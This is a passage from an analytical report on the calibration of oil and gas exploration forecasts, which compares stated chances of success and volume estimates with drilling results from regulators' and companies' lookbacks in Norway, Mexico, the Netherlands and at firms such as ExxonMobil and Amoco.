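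In the Norwegian reports, operators submit the forecast and the result together, up to six months after drilling, so a company could adjust its forecast in hindsight. Doing so would presumably make the forecast look more accurate than it was. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *More well data becomes available* (2021) adds that the reports vary in quality and that some contain only basic estimates. The results are also early estimates, which operators do not update after drilling more wells on the discovery. Milkov cites a study of 40 Norwegian fields in which the reserves estimated when companies planned the development were almost 20% higher than those estimated after production began. If estimates of discoveries tend to fall like this, the original forecasts were too high by more than the lookbacks show.

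Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this because the regulator can keep the reports confidential for up to 20 years. Its first public release, in 2021, covered wells from 1990 to 2000.

Discoveries elsewhere have also been smaller than forecast. The consultancy Westwood compared pre-drill and post-drill volumes for 220 discoveries since 2008. It found that 78% were smaller than the P50, when half should have been, and 28% were smaller than the P90, when a tenth should have been. In frontier areas, where companies have drilled little, 45% were smaller than the P90. Westwood had to assume that the single figures companies publish are P50s. If they are averages, which are higher, most discoveries would fall short even if the forecasts were unbiased, including about 65% of discoveries at prospects like Lantern. That could explain some of the 78%, but probably not all of it.

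### More discoveries than forecast

Companies underestimated their chances of finding any oil or gas. The following comparison comes from Milkov, who took the Norwegian figures from a 2005 study by Blystad and Søndenå and the Dutch figures from Janssen's 2019 study of wells operated by ten companies. Success here means geological success, which includes discoveries too small to develop. The forecast numbers of discoveries are calculated from the average chances of success.

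| | Norway, 1990–2002 | Netherlands, 2005–18 | Mexico, 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | 300 | 126 | 80 |
| Average stated chance | 29% | 53% | 35% |
| Success rate | 45% | 64% | 58% |
| Discoveries forecast | 87 | 67 | 28 |
| Discoveries made | 134 | 81 | 46 |
| Volume found, as a share of total risked volume | 55% | 70% | 89% (71 wells) |

If the wells were independent, the surplus of discoveries would be about six standard deviations in Norway, four in Mexico and two and a half in the Netherlands. Milkov calculated that, under the Mexican forecasts, the probability of 46 or more discoveries was about 0.0015%.

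That probability is too low, because wells that share a source rock or a seal tend to succeed or fail together. If every pair of Mexican wells had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of discoveries would rise from about 4 to about 13, and a surplus of 18 would be unremarkable. The average correlation was probably lower, because the wells were in several basins. Still, the agreement between three countries is better evidence of pessimism than the tiny probability calculated for Mexico.

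Annual figures are much less reliable. In *Hydrocarbon Exploration in the Netherlands* (2012), the Dutch state company EBN plotted the average stated chance of success against the actual success rate for each year from 2005 to 2011. With a dozen wells in a year, luck alone typically moves the success rate by about 14 percentage points, which is more than the overall Dutch gap between stated chance and success rate.

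The bottom row of the table shows that the higher number of discoveries did not make up for their smaller size. In Norway, companies made 1.5 times as many discoveries as they had forecast but found only 55% of the forecast volume. If stated chances and volumes were unrelated, the average discovery was about 36% of its forecast size, so companies overstated sizes by a factor of 2.8. This is close to the regulator's figure of 2.5, as expected, because the two sets of wells overlap. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.7 for the Netherlands.

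Norwegian explorers also partly misjudged why wells would fail. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Fact box 3.4 Analysing dry exploration wells* covers more than 300 targets from 2007 to 2019. For each target, the regulator treated the condition with the lowest pre-drill probability as the main risk and compared these risks with the causes of failure. In the Norwegian Sea, source and migration were the main risk for 22% of targets but caused more than 40% of the failures. Source and migration also caused more failures than forecast in the North Sea (47%), although its main source rock is among the best in the world. Traps worked more often than forecast in both areas.

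Some of this mismatch would appear even if every forecast were perfect. In 100 prospects like Lantern, the trap is always the main risk, with a 50% chance of failing, but in 20 of the 70 dry holes the trap would be sound and the reservoir or source would have failed. A fairer test would compare the average probability given to each condition with how often that condition held.

### Eighty wells in Mexico

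The Mexican study is the most detailed of the three, and it did not depend on any company's cooperation. Mexico's National Hydrocarbons Commission, then the regulator, discussed planned wells in recorded public sessions. Milkov took the forecasts for 375 prospects from these recordings and the drilling results from the commission's published reports. Companies drilled 85 of the prospects, but five wells had mechanical problems or missed their targets, which left 80.

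The recorded forecasts are somewhat ambiguous. The commission did not define success, and Milkov took it to mean finding oil or gas that flows. The commission gave one volume for each prospect, which Milkov took to be the average success-case volume. The stated chances may also apply to the best point on each prospect, although some wells were probably drilled lower on the flank. If so, the companies were even more pessimistic than the figures suggest.

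The forecasts were too low across their whole range. The largest group, 52 wells given a 21–40% chance of success, had an average forecast of 30% and a success rate of 52%. The success rate was 33 percentage points above the average forecast for the eight wells given chances of 20% or less, and 19 points above it for the 18 wells in the 41–60% group.

The forecasts did have some resolution. Milkov divided the wells at a stated chance of success of 35%. The 34 wells above 35% had an average forecast of 48%, and 74% of them succeeded. The 46 wells below it had an average forecast of 25%, and 46% of them succeeded. The ranking alone would have given a manager some help in choosing where to drill.

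The percentages themselves were less accurate. Wells that became discoveries had been given an average chance of 38%, and dry holes 30%. The Brier score would have been 0.26 even if every well had been given exactly the average for its group, and any spread around those averages makes it worse. Giving every well a 50% chance would have scored better, at 0.25.

Milkov was unsure whether the eight-point gap between the average forecasts for discoveries and dry holes was good. A perfect forecaster would have a gap of 100 points, which is unrealistic. The well-calibrated team in the earlier example, which gave half its prospects 70% and the other half 10%, would have a gap of about 38 points. A well-calibrated team whose forecasts all lay between 20% and 50% would have a gap of less than ten, so a small gap can mean that the geology did not justify more confident forecasts. The Norwegian wells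 of 1990–2002 had a similar gap of about seven points. Their forecasts averaged 29% overall and 33% for the discoveries, which implies about 26% for the dry holes.

In *Integrate instead of ignoring*, Milkov (2017) examined 25 exploration wells that Lundin Petroleum drilled in Norway from 2011 to 2015. The 13 discoveries had an average forecast chance of success of 25%, and the 12 dry holes averaged 27%, so the forecasts did not separate the two groups. With so few wells, a modest ability to tell good prospects from bad could have gone undetected. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about five points. There is clearer evidence that the forecasts were too pessimistic, since they implied six or seven discoveries and there were 13.

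In some areas, forecasters may find little that predicts success. Milkov and Navidi (2019), in *Randomness, Serendipity and Luck in Petroleum Exploration*, analysed the success rates of 733 companies in wells from 2008–17. They estimated that luck accounted for about 39% of the variation between companies in geological success. Results were essentially random in frontier areas, while skill mattered more where companies had already drilled many wells.

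### A total that was nearly right

The 71 Mexican wells with known volumes had a total risked volume of 3,325 million barrels of oil equivalent, a unit that also counts gas. They found 2,966 million, only 11% less. Dividing the wells by type of operator shows how the two totals came to be so close.

| | Pemex (state company) | International companies | Local companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells with a known result | 46 | 22 | 12 |
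| Average stated chance | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| Success rate | 61% | 45% | 67% |
| Wells with a known volume | 43 | 18 | 10 |
| Total risked volume (million barrels) | 855 | 2,415 | 56 |
| Volume found (million barrels) | 2,059 | 789 | 118 |

International companies found a third of the volume they had forecast, while Pemex found 2.4 times what it had forecast. These errors offset each other, so the combined forecast nearly matched the total found. The match also depended on timing, because companies had found about half of the expected volume after the first 53 wells, and four large Pemex discoveries then made up almost all of the shortfall.

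Companies also underestimated the number of discoveries and overestimated their average size, and these two errors offset each other. At an average chance of success of 35%, they should have expected about 25 discoveries from the 71 wells, and those discoveries would have had to average more than 130 million barrels to reach the forecast total. They made 37, averaging 80 million. Many of the largest prospects were dry. Forecasts of volume in the event of success averaged 204 million barrels for the wells that failed and 93 million for those that succeeded.

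Forecasts for individual discoveries were poor, and 21 of the 37 were wrong by more than a factor of two. Pemex's Kuun discovery was 12 times larger than forecast, while a well by the local company Newpek found about 1/190 of the amount forecast. The forecasts scored about 0.2 on the Cumulative Area Test, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

The forecast volumes can look too high or too low, depending on whether an analyst uses the median or the average. The median discovery held 76% of its forecast volume, which suggests overestimation. But four discoveries were so much larger than forecast that the average ratio of actual to forecast volume was 1.5, which suggests underestimation. The Norwegian figures are also averages, so part of the difference between studies could come from the method.

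The international companies' shortfall is based on only six discoveries. One of them, Sayulita, operated by the Italian company Eni, was 475 million barrels smaller than forecast, which accounts for about 40% of the combined shortfall. The companies' success rate is also weak evidence that they judged chances better than Pemex did, because they expected about seven discoveries in 22 wells and made ten, a difference that luck could easily explain.

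Milkov could not check coverage because the commission published no P90 or P10. A forecast of 50 million barrels for a discovery that holds 150 million is reasonable if the range was 10 to 200 million, but bad if it was 40 to 65 million. The Mexican record therefore shows that the errors were large, but not how confident the forecasters were.

### Unclear definitions

Some of the apparent bias could come from scoring a forecast against the wrong outcome. In *A review of exploration activity and results 2015-2017 on the NCS*, a presentation for the Norwegian regulator, Veding noted that the regulator's data do not show how operators define success. A stated chance of success could refer to any discovery or only to one above a minimum size, and the regulator has no record of that minimum or of whether operators adjusted the chance for the position of the well.

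This ambiguity could make accurate forecasts appear to contain both familiar errors. Suppose that discoveries at prospects like Lantern hold 20, 60 or 180 million barrels, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. A company that counts only discoveries of at least 60 million barrels as successes will correctly forecast a 21% chance of success and an average volume of 111 million barrels. It drills 100 such prospects and makes 30 discoveries averaging 84 million barrels. An analyst who counts all 30 as successes will wrongly conclude that the company understated its chances and overstated its volumes.

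The Norwegian gap is small enough for this explanation to work. About 35% of the 134 discoveries would have to be smaller than the companies' minimum to reduce the count to the 87 forecast, compared with 39% in Mexico and 17% in the Netherlands. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration* reports that about 730 exploration wells from 2000 to 2025 made about 370 discoveries, a geological success rate of about 50%. Companies have developed or are expected to develop about 240 of these discoveries, equal to 33% of the wells. The share of discoveries they are not expected to develop is also 35%, possibly by coincidence. However, companies that use a geological minimum commonly set it at only 1–10 million barrels, which is usually well below what would pay for development.

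The explanation can be tested against the total volume. In the Lantern example, the company expects 2,340 million barrels and finds 2,520 million, because the small discoveries it did not count add a little. A difference in definitions should therefore leave the forecast total about right or slightly low. In Norway, companies found only 55% of their forecast total. Luck is unlikely to be the reason, since the total for 300 wells has a standard deviation of about 12% on the assumptions used earlier for Lantern. Definitions may account for much of the pessimism about Norwegian discoveries, but they cannot account for the shortfall in volume.

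The Dutch wells found 30% less than forecast, but the forecast total has a standard deviation of about 19%, so these wells are weaker evidence. Mexico's results closely matched the forecast, but with a standard deviation of about 25%, the match is little evidence about definitions or skill.

A company can be too pessimistic about geological success and too optimistic about economic success at the same time. Quirk and colleagues (2018), in *Can oil and gas exploration deliver on prediction?*, blamed the industry's disappointing results on oversized volume estimates, which lead companies to overestimate the chance of economic success. They thought estimates of geological chance were usually sound in proven areas. The two success rates can differ widely. In Norway in 2014–18, 49% of wells were geological successes and 20% were commercial ones, according to Westwood's *Success from high impact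 drilling badly needed to revive flagging exploration performance*.

### Selection

Companies choose which prospects to drill, and the prospects with the highest estimates tend to be the ones they have overestimated. In Mexico, companies seem to have selected mainly on estimated size. The average stated chance of success was 33% for all 375 prospects and 34% for those drilled, but the average success-case volume was about 96 million barrels for all prospects and 168 million for those drilled. Part of the difference in volume arose because companies drilled a larger share of their offshore prospects, which are bigger, but drilled prospects were also larger than average within the onshore and offshore groups.

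Selection should therefore have inflated the volume forecasts but barely affected the estimated chances of discovery. It may well explain part of why volumes were overstated by international companies and in Norway. It does not explain why companies found more oil and gas reservoirs than they expected, or why Pemex's discoveries were larger than forecast even though Pemex also chose which wells to drill.

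### Neglected base rates

Milkov attributed Lundin's errors to base-rate neglect, which means judging a case on its own details while ignoring how often similar cases succeed. Lundin's geologists had set their chances of success too low and their volumes too high relative to the Norwegian record. Milkov suggested that explorers ignore the record because they do not think it applies to their own prospect.

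Forecasts that ignore the historical success rate can be much less accurate than the rate itself. Milkov and Navidi put the recent Norwegian success rate at about 40–50%. Forecasting 45% for each of the 25 Lundin wells would have given a Brier score of about 0.25. Lundin's geologists studied each prospect in detail, but their forecasts, which averaged 25% for discoveries and 27% for dry holes, had a worse score of 0.33 at best.

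Base rate neglect alone does not explain why the errors go in a particular direction. The conference abstract *Base Rate Neglect* (2017) describes some companies whose average stated chance of success was well above the local success rate and others whose average was below it. An outdated base rate would explain more. The Norwegian success rate rose from about 20% to its present level over 50 years, while discoveries became smaller as companies used up the obvious large structures. A geologist who relied on memories of earlier decades would set the chance too low and the volume too high. Nobody has tested this directly, and it does not fit Pemex, which set its volumes too low.

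The usual method of calculating the chance could add to the pessimism. If a team multiplies three probabilities that are each 14% too low, a true chance of 45% becomes 29%, a drop as large as the whole Norwegian gap. A reviewer might see each of the three judgements as only slightly cautious.

### Pressure to sell a prospect

Self-interest may also influence geologists' estimates. Rose (2014) lists this motivational bias among the five most common biases in exploration. Teams compete for a limited drilling budget, and a large prospect is more likely to get a well. Veding suggested internal competition and the wish to meet management's expectations as possible reasons for the poor Norwegian volume forecasts.

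The direct evidence is limited. In the Mexican study, Milkov wrote that there were many anecdotes about companies encouraging geologists to sell their prospects, but no published proof. He also cited Rose's 1987 argument that government geologists, who had less to gain from a favourable estimate, had made relatively better forecasts.

Pressure to sell a prospect should raise both the stated volume and the stated chance of success, but the chances were too low. Overstating the volume can still make a prospect attractive, because its appeal depends on both estimates. In Norway, the high volumes outweighed the low chances, and the total risked volume was 1.8 times what companies found. A low chance also protects a geologist from blame if the well is dry, and managers may lower the chance themselves if they suspect exaggeration. Quirk and colleagues found that about three-quarters of practitioners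 thought teams usually assessed the chance of success correctly or set it too high, but in Norway, the Netherlands and Mexico, teams set it too low.

Pemex is again the hardest case to explain. Its geologists understated both the chances of success and the volumes. Local companies did the same on a much smaller scale. If pressure to sell distorted the Mexican forecasts, it did so mainly at the international companies, whose 18 wells are too few to distinguish its effect from selection or bad luck. Companies that review their own forecasts, as in the lookback Rudolph and Goulding published for ExxonMobil, have an advantage because they can find out how they defined success and who set the final number.

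## What oil companies reported about their own forecasts

ExxonMobil compared its forecasts with the results of 553 wildcat wells drilled from 1994 to 2015, almost twice as many as in the Norwegian comparison. Rudolph and Goulding concluded that the company had been objective about both the chance of success and the volumes, meaning that its overestimates and underestimates roughly balanced out. Its forecasts also separated risky prospects from safer ones and large prospects from small ones.

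Forecasts for single wells were much less accurate. According to AAPG's summary of the same data, the median volume error was 40% for successful wildcats and 20% for 204 projects to develop or redevelop known fields. If the wildcat errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the forecasts for about a quarter of the discoveries would have been off by more than a factor of two, compared with 57% in Mexico.

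*Managing Uncertainties for Exploration Success* (2019) reports that ExxonMobil's geological success rate was about 50% and its economic success rate 35%, and that the company had slightly underestimated both. AAPG gives an economic rate of about 30%, possibly for a narrower group of wells. With 553 wells, luck would typically change a success rate by only two percentage points, so a bias as large as Norway's 16 points or Mexico's 23 would have been obvious. A bias of two or three points is harder to establish because the two reported economic rates differ by about five points.

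The overall averages combine very different kinds of exploration. A play is a group of prospects that depend on the same geology. When ExxonMobil drilled the first wells in a new play, about 20% found producible oil or gas and 10% found enough to be profitable, but the successes were very large. As plays matured, discoveries became smaller and success rates rose, then fell again in the oldest plays. Knowing how mature each play was may therefore explain some of the company's apparent skill.

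### Too little confidence in a good signal

Oil or gas in a rock can change how the rock reflects sound. Seismic surveys sometimes detect this change, which geologists call a direct hydrocarbon indicator. Rudolph and Goulding found that ExxonMobil's prospects with such indicators succeeded about twice as often as those without. The company had raised its forecasts for prospects with indicators, but they were still too low.

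Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the size of the adjustment. Suppose an indicator appears at half of all prospects that contain oil and at a quarter of those that don't. For Lantern, which has a 30% chance of success, finding an indicator would raise the chance to (0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.25), or 46%. If the survey was good enough to reveal an indicator and found none, the chance would fall to 22%. A team that found an indicator and raised its estimate only from 30% to 35% would be adjusting too little.

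ExxonMobil later built this calculation into its method. Monigle, Hedayati and Goulding (2024), in *Direct Hydrocarbon Indicators*, describe a system that starts with the geological chance and adjusts it for the indicators and how visible they should be at that site. They report that, in the company's own benchmarking, the system separates successes from failures 50–60% better than either the geological chance or the indicator score alone, and is 30–40% more accurate.

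### Good years and bad years at Anadarko

The US company Anadarko Petroleum created a Risk Consistency Team in 2004 to review every exploration well before drilling. *Anadarko Petroleum Exploration Lookback 2004-18* (Boyd, 2019) reports that the company's geologists were very good at predicting success for wells with a stated 30–80% chance of success. They were too pessimistic about wells in the 20–29% range and too optimistic about those above 80%. None of the few wells below 20% succeeded.

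How much this proves depends on the number of wells, which is unclear. Boyd gives a total of "over 50" in 15 years but also mentions years with more than ten. Hennings, an Anadarko manager, put the company's deepwater drilling at 20 exploration and appraisal wells a year in *The Power of the Portfolio*, an article from about 2013. (Appraisal wells measure an existing discovery.) If the total really was close to 50, each ten-point band would have held fewer than ten wells on average. Luck alone would then typically move the success rate in a band by 16 points or more, so close agreement in every band would itself have been lucky.

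Boyd found that the teams predicted both chances and volumes well in years with more than ten exploration wells and poorly in years with fewer. A perfect forecaster would show much the same pattern. If the average chance of success is 45%, the typical gap between forecast and result is 22 percentage points in a year with five wells and 13 points in a year with 15. In an article for SPE Norway (2017), Kunjan simulated perfect forecasters with chances of success from 10% to 50%. Their results bore little relation to the forecast chances over the first ten wells but matched them closely after 5,000. Anadarko's bad years are therefore weak evidence that its geologists forecast worse in those years.

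However, luck doesn't explain the errors in volume well, because Anadarko's estimates were too high throughout the 15 years. The review team tried to correct this by insisting on a very small P99, the volume that a discovery has a 99% chance of exceeding. Boyd writes that the company never fully overcame the problem.

Hennings had given a more favorable account, in which Anadarko's annual lookbacks found total volumes within a few percentage points of the risked forecast. Both accounts could be true if opposite errors cancelled out in the total, as they did in Mexico. Hennings also reported a 70% success rate, against an industry average below 50%, but Anadarko's figure seems to include appraisal wells, which are much more likely to succeed. A high success rate is not evidence of accurate forecasting anyway, because drilling fewer risky wells also raises it. McMaster and Carragher report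 in *Fourteen Years of Risk Assessment at Amoco and BP* that the commercial success rate rose from below 20% to above 60% while the companies cut high-risk wells from over 60% of their drilling to under 10%.

### Twenty-seven disappointing wells

The least flattering company study covers 27 exploration wells that a mid-sized US company, apparently Pennzoil, drilled in 1997 and 1998. Padgett (2000), in *Calibration of Chance of Success estimates for a mid-sized independent E&P company*, used the company's stated chances of success and the smallest field worth developing at each prospect to simulate how many economic discoveries it should have expected. The simulation gave five, but the company made two.

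Padgett calculated how much the stated chances would have to be reduced to match the results. US offshore forecasts had to be divided by two or three, so a stated 20% chance was really 7–10%. Forecasts outside the US had to be divided by four to six or more, which reduced 20% to 3–5%. US onshore forecasts needed no correction.

These divisors are very uncertain. If the forecasts had been accurate, the company would still have had about a one in ten chance of making two or fewer economic discoveries. Luck matters more when the wells are divided among three business units. Even with accurate forecasts, a unit with nine average wells would have about a 16% chance of making no economic discoveries, and that result is compatible with almost any large divisor.

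The error may also have been in the volume forecasts. Lantern's 15% economic chance was based on half of its possible discoveries being large enough to be profitable. If its true volumes were half those forecast, only about a fifth would be large enough, and the economic chance would fall to about 6%. An analyst who trusted the volumes would conclude that the stated chance should be divided by 2.4, even though the geologists had judged it perfectly. Padgett's offshore result may therefore reflect the same overestimation of volumes that regulators found in Norway.

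### Earlier admissions

Shell's study compares two ways of forecasting within one company, so the difference in results is hard to attribute to the skill of different companies. From 1975 Shell used a computer simulation to assess prospects worldwide. For the supply of oil and gas and the seal's ability to hold them, the program combined the geologists' inputs with statistics from a large worldwide set of cases. It had no such calibration for the reservoir and the existence of a trap. Sluijk and Parker (1984), in *Comparison of Predrilling Predictions with Post-Drilling Outcomes, Using Shell's Prospect Appraisal System*, found that geologists did fairly well on the calibrated questions but showed "serious overestimation/overconfidence" on the others. However, the calibrated questions may have been easier.

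Santos, an Australian company, tracked its forecasts from 1993 to 1996. *Measuring Exploration Performance and Improving Exploration Predictions* (Johns, Squire and Ryan, 1998) reported that its geologists had forecast too much oil, mainly because they overestimated the area the oil covered and the thickness of the productive rock. Their gas forecasts were more realistic, and their oil forecasts improved somewhat. In the deep offshore campaigns of the 1980s and 1990s, BP's explorers found less than half the volumes they had forecast, according to AAPG Explorer's *A Player in the Emergence of E&P Risk Analysis*.

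Writing about the US company Unocal in *Risk Analysis*, Alexander and Lohr (2000) recommended written guidelines, independent oversight and close tracking of results. Milkov's study of Mexican wells lists Unocal among the companies that underestimated their chances of success. The total volume Unocal found was close to its forecast, but only because of a single discovery.

| Company | Wells | Stated chances | Stated volumes |
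|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil, 1994–2015 | 553 | Slightly too low | About right on average |
| Anadarko, 2004–18 | "Over 50" | About right from 30% to 80% | Too high |
| Pennzoil, 1997–98 | 27 | Too high, except onshore US | Possibly too high |
| Shell, from 1975 | – | Overconfident about traps | Reservoirs overestimated |
| Santos, 1993–96 | – | – | Too high for oil, closer for gas |
| Unocal, 1990s | – | Too low | Total about right, thanks to one discovery |

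### Do companies flatter themselves?

Milkov argued that companies used to admit large gaps between forecasts and results, but their recent papers are cheerful and "self-complimentary". Milkov's examples were Rudolph and Goulding on ExxonMobil, Boyd on Anadarko, a 2015 presentation by Möller on the German company Wintershall, and a 2021 paper by van Mastrigt and Quinn. Because independent studies kept finding the same errors, Milkov wanted governments to make companies disclose their forecasts before drilling.

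Boyd praised Anadarko's exploration but admitted that the volumes it found had fallen short of its forecasts for 15 years. Bond and colleagues describe 14 sets of results from the mid-1980s to 2015, some published and some from private consulting work. These include Möller's Wintershall data and results from Unocal, Chevron and the Norwegian licence applications. In these sets, far more than a fifth of discoveries fell into the lowest fifth of the forecast range. Bond and colleagues work for a firm that advises companies on forecasting, and companies with poor forecasts are probably more likely to hire it. Even so, the private results they have seen resemble the regulators' findings more than ExxonMobil's.

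ExxonMobil remains the main exception. The best answer to Milkov is that the company knows how it defined success, while outsiders have to guess. Rudolph and Goulding also reported findings unflattering to the company, such as large errors for single wells and excessive caution about direct indicators.

### Skill

ExxonMobil may simply have been better at forecasting. Bond and colleagues point to its structured reviews by senior advisers, its long use of the same standards worldwide and its single model for judging risk. It also drilled about 25 wildcat wells a year, enough for its geologists to learn from. *Post-Appraisal*, a conference abstract, describes an unnamed leading company with a 20-year record of well-calibrated forecasts of both the chance of success and the volumes found, and attributes that record to dedicated teams and a large number of forecasts. If that company is ExxonMobil,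 the abstract adds no independent evidence.

The economic forecasts support this explanation. ExxonMobil expected slightly too few economic discoveries, whereas the industry usually expected too many, according to *Can oil and gas exploration deliver on prediction?* About 70% of ExxonMobil's geological successes were also economic, compared with about 40% that were commercial in Norway in 2014–18. But this share would also be high for a company that drills only large targets or does not count small discoveries as successes.

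### Definitions

ExxonMobil leaves small discoveries out of its count of successes. *Turning dry holes from disasters to exploration wisdom* explains that the company's geologists count a reservoir as a failure if it is too thin to hold a minimum volume set in advance. Many other companies count a well as a success if any oil or gas flows, and treat a thin reservoir as an error in the volume forecast.

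Suppose that one in five of ExxonMobil's geological failures found some producible oil or gas but less than the minimum. Under the more common definition, its success rate would have been 60% instead of 50%. To an outsider, its forecasts would have looked about ten points too low, close to the Dutch gap of 11, and its volume forecasts would have looked too high for the same reason.

ExxonMobil's method is legitimate if the company sets the minimum before drilling and uses the same one for the forecast and the result. If it changed the minimum afterwards, it could count a disappointing discovery as a dry hole. This would normally make the stated chances look too high. But if the company had made the industry's usual errors, with chances too low and volumes too high, reclassifying its smallest discoveries would make both forecasts look more accurate. There is no evidence that ExxonMobil did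 this, but good results on both measures do not rule it out.

### Selective publication

Companies choose whether to publish their lookbacks. Citron (2020), in *Performance Tracking*, describes published studies as "few and far between" and suggests that they take courage. *Turning dry holes from disasters to exploration wisdom* gives two reasons for the shortage: well results can help competitors, and some companies treat a dry hole as a disgrace.

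Selective publication can make a biased industry look accurate. Suppose 20 companies each drill 50 wells like Lantern, and all overstate volumes so much that each should expect to find only 70% of its forecast total. Luck would typically move a company's result by about 21 percentage points. About three companies would find at least 90% of their forecast, and those three would average about 100%. If only those three published their results, readers would conclude that oil companies forecast volumes without bias.

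Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain ExxonMobil's result. With 553 similar wells, luck would typically change the total by only about six percentage points, and turning a 30% shortfall into an accurate total would have taken five times that much. Selective publication is a greater concern, because a company that finds its forecasts were good has more reason to publish than one that finds they were bad. But that is more a reason to doubt that ExxonMobil is typical than to doubt its own result.

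Two of the more candid studies appeared after the companies had been bought. Padgett had left by the time the Pennzoil results came out, and he thanked Devon Energy, which had bought the business, for permission to present them. Boyd's lookback appeared in September 2019, the month after Occidental completed its purchase of Anadarko. Two cases prove little, though, and Santos published its optimistic oil forecasts while it was still independent. Some unpublished results also show underestimates. Citron describes a large US company that underestimated its volumes from 2012 to 2016 because of a single reservoir in one area.

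ExxonMobil's forecasts were probably better than average, though its definition of success makes it hard to say by how much. Anadarko's results are closer to the independent findings, since it estimated the chance of success fairly accurately but overestimated volumes.

### What outsiders cannot check

Repeating ExxonMobil's lookback would require a list of every well, the last forecast for each before drilling, the minimum size that counted as a success, and the date that minimum was set. The company holds those records. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the study left out awkward wells, such as those that missed their targets, or whether the results would hold under the more common definition of success.

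An auditor would also need the date of each estimate of a discovery's size, since later drilling can change the estimate. For Anadarko, the missing figures include the number of wells in each band and year, and the stated volume ranges.

Much larger private records exist. *A calibrated prospect appraisal system* (1990) describes an annual review at Shell that compared predictions with results for every exploration well in the group. Publishing such a record after the leases expired would tell competitors little about where to drill, and would let outsiders test whether the accuracy ExxonMobil reported is rare among large companies.

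## Whether reviews, feedback and incentives improved exploration forecasts

Norwegian explorers overestimated the size of their discoveries as badly in 1998–2007 as in 1990–97, even though the companies had joined the regulator's 1997 project on forecasting errors and helped design a standard form for reporting predictions and results. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate found overestimates again in areas licensed in later rounds. It reported smaller overestimates for 2007–16 but counted them differently, so it is unclear whether forecasts improved after 2007.

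Milkov (2022) concluded more broadly that explorers had not learned to make better predictions in 30 years. The gap between stated chances and success rates was wider in Mexico in 2019–21 than in Norway in 1990–2002, but this comparison is weaker than the Norwegian one because different companies were drilling in different rocks. A search of the industry's technical papers for "uncertainty" or "risk" finds more than 53,000, but according to an article published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), the industry still does not know how to assess uncertainty reliably.

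Several companies nevertheless reported that their own forecasts improved. Both findings could be true, since a few companies can improve without changing the industry average much.

### Independent reviewers

An assurance team has less reason to want a well drilled than the team proposing the prospect. It also sees prospects from the whole company, so it can notice when one team gives a 30% chance to a prospect that another team would give 50%. Bond and colleagues recommend that the assurance team report to the head of exploration, because a regional manager competing for drilling money may pressure reviewers. They also recommend that it meet the technical team early, review large prospects several times and send written comments within a week.

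The best-known case is Chevron, whose overseas business introduced a system in 1989 for assessing every prospect in the same way and comparing the forecasts with drilling results. Otis and Schneidermann (1997) describe it in *A Process for Evaluating Exploration Prospects*. Otis (1995), in *Five Year Look Back at Risk Assessment and Estimation of Hydrocarbon Volumes*, reported that explorers had been too pessimistic about the chances of safe ventures and too optimistic about those of risky ones. The results suggested a chance of success better than one in four for proven plays in producing areas, but worse than one in eight for unproven plays elsewhere. Volume ranges had been too narrow or too high, so Chevron changed how staff set them, and Otis wrote that recent ranges were more accurate.

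A second abstract, Otis's *A Five Year Look-Back at Exploration Value-Added*, described the results for 1990–94 as consistent with the predictions. Neither abstract gives figures. The abstracts may not conflict, because the two errors can cancel out in a total. Otis later told Bond and colleagues that the biggest gain in predictability came from combining the new assessment method with rigorous reviews. Chevron's results cannot show how much the reviews would have achieved alone.

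At other companies, large errors persisted despite review. *Evolution of Mobil's methods to evaluate exploration and producing opportunities* reports that Mobil compared its wildcat results with predictions and used peer reviews, but continued to overestimate volumes. Mobil then added "reality checks" and changed the shape of its volume distributions. BP started analysing its accuracy in the early 1980s, but Harper found that its estimated chances of success were still too low over the 15 years from 1983, although much of the bias disappeared if only economic discoveries counted as successes. Harper also found the same bunching at BP as at Chevron. Anadarko's review team examined every exploration well for 15 years, but the company still overestimated volumes.

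Bond and colleagues, who sell advice on assurance, acknowledge complaints that it delays projects, stifles creativity and ties up experienced staff. They attribute these problems mainly to poor design or implementation. They may be right, but if every failure is attributed to poor design or implementation, no result could count against assurance itself. They also write that the only true alternative is no oversight before investment, which leaves out cheaper options such as a written checklist or a comparison with past success rates.

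Bond and colleagues' 2019 survey of assurance staff at 36 organisations, including some government agencies, may help to explain why the industry's record improved so little. Respondents said lookbacks were working well, but that record keeping and the detail of post-drill reviews needed improvement. Assurance teams did not always share their comparisons of forecasts and results with the technical staff, which Bond and colleagues found the most revealing result. Geologists who never see these comparisons cannot learn from them, so their next forecasts start with the same bias. Some companies also had little to share. *Turning dry holes from disasters to exploration wisdom* cites a survey of 37 larger companies with assurance teams, of which only 60% systematically reviewed wells after drilling.

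### Paying for accurate totals

A chart by McMaster and Carragher shows that Amoco, a US company that later merged with BP, found between 37% and 48% less than it had forecast in its first three years of formal risk assessment, from 1990. Each year's total was below the P80 of the forecast for the whole drilling programme, the volume that the programme was given an 80% chance of exceeding. Management then offered technical staff a reward, as part of their pay, if the total fell between P70 and P30.

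Over the next three years the shortfall was between 1% and 14%. In the seventh year Amoco found 42% more than forecast, almost entirely because of two of its 48 wells. The post-drill review found that the forecasts for both wells used the same faulty conversion of seismic travel times into depths. The company corrected the method everywhere, and the following year's total was back within management's limits.

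The early bias was real. An unbiased company would fall below its P80 three years in a row only 0.8% of the time, and Amoco drilled at least 28 exploration wells each year. The later results are better than good calibration would usually produce. A well-calibrated company has a 40% chance of landing between P70 and P30 in any one year, and about a 9% chance of doing so in at least four years out of five. Amoco did so in four out of five, if management's limits were the same as the reward range. It may have been lucky, or its stated ranges may have become wider than necessary.

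Staff could earn this reward more often by widening their ranges. Suppose the programme's total follows a bell curve and staff know its true spread. If they state twice that spread, the distance between P70 and P30 doubles and their chance of a reward rises from 40% to about 70%. They would be paid more for less useful forecasts. Lowering the forecasts instead would not work for long, because staff also lose the reward when the company finds too much. Paying them by the continuous ranked probability score would remove the incentive to widen their ranges.

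Forecasts are judged against the size of a new discovery, which is itself an estimate, so the people who make that estimate should not share in the reward. Because Amoco based its reward on the annual total, staff could earn the money with chances of success that were too low and volumes that were too high, as long as the two errors cancelled.

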